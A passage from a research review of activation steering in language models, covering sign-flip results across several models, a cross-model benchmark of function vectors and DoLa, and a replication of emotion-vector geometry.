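Their results don't support this. They classify Llama as a pure amplifier, but steering flipped 35 percent of its held-out minus signs on determinants and 93 percent on integrals, the highest rate in the study. Qwen, which they call the purest stamp, had the lowest rates after Phi, at 24 percent on determinants and 40 percent on integrals. In Gemma, layer 58 acted as a stamp on determinant errors and an amplifier on integral errors, yet steering flipped a larger share of the minus signs on integrals.

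The arithmetic of the edit explains why the distinction shouldn't matter for minus signs. Suppose a layer directly contributes c logits to the margin of the written sign. Subtraction changes this contribution to (1 − α)c, so

Δmargin ≈ −αc

if later layers don't respond. When the model writes a minus, c is positive for both stamps and amplifiers, and subtraction lowers the margin in both cases. When the model writes a plus, c is negative for a stamp and positive for an amplifier. Subtraction should then strengthen the plus in a model with stamps and weaken it in a model with amplifiers.

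That prediction does better. On determinant errors with a plus sign, steering flipped 29 of 68 signs in Llama, 2 of 131 in Gemma and none of 104 in Qwen. The distinction therefore helps predict what happens to plus signs, but not how easily a model's minus signs flip.

For minus signs, a better forecast would sum αc over the steered layers and compare the total with the margin in each case. On Phi's held-out determinant errors, c averaged 1.67 and 1.16 logits at the two steered layers. At α = 3, the formula therefore predicts a drop of about 8.5 logits, close to the measured 8.0 and far below the typical margin. In Llama, it predicts a drop of 8.4 logits, and the measured drop was 7.2. But when the researchers steered only Llama's layer 79 with α = 2, the formula predicted a drop of 3.4 logits and the measured drop was 1.7, so the close agreement for two layers may be partly luck. Researchers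 could test the formula in a sixth model by registering these forecasts before steering it.

### Earlier methods across many models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of steering methods across models, shows how much the results depend on the settings. It tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used function vectors and task vectors to make models perform tasks such as translation without examples in the prompt. A task vector is an activation from a prompt with examples, which the researchers copy into a run without examples.

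The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations in which steering recovered at least a given share of the accuracy the model reached with five examples.

| Share of accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

A failure with default settings is weak evidence that function vectors don't work in a model, since searching for better settings more than doubled the number of combinations that recovered 90 percent of the accuracy. The search covered every layer, eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads, or 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers. Da Silva and colleagues reported the best result on a test set of only 50 word pairs, so the successes are probably overstated. The failures are more convincing because,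 even with this advantage, function vectors recovered less than half the accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations.

These failures refute the claim that function vectors work for any model and task. They don't refute the original finding that about ten attention heads are enough in the model GPT-J, but they show that ten aren't enough in every model. In Mistral-7B, the vector for naming a country's capital had little effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the model's heads.

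The same study tested DoLa, a method for improving factual accuracy that contrasts the token probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier one. DoLa doesn't change the activations, but its results show that gains in one model family may not hold in others. In the original Llama 7B, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26 to 32 percent. Of nine other models, one improved by 3 points, five didn't change and three got worse.

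### The same geometry in different models

Some properties replicate well across models. Hollowell repeated an analysis of 171 emotion vectors, first done in Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without instruction tuning. In all six models, the direction along which the vectors varied most correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at 0.71 to 0.78. The next direction correlated less strongly with ratings of how intense or calm the emotion is. All six models passed a test of this pattern that Hollowell had fixed before running it.

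One of Hollowell's registered predictions was that the leading direction would account for a larger share of the variation in larger models. In the untuned models, the share instead fell from 31.6 percent in the smallest to 26.7 percent in the largest.

The study measured how the vectors are arranged but did not test steering with them. Part of the arrangement already appeared in each model's table of token vectors, before any layer had run, where the correlation with pleasantness was about 0.5. Models may therefore share the pattern partly because they learn from similar uses of emotion words, even if they use the directions differently.

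Hollowell's results suggest a stricter test of steering across models. Hollowell fitted linear maps from one model's vectors to another's using four fifths of the emotions. For the typical emotion left out, the mapped vector was closer to that emotion's own vector in the second model than to the vector for any of the other 170 emotions. A researcher could map a steering vector this way and add it to the second model without computing a new one there. If it changed the behaviour more than mapped random vectors did, and ablating it also had an effect, that would be evidence that both models use corresponding directions. Similar effects from two separately built vectors don't provide that evidence.
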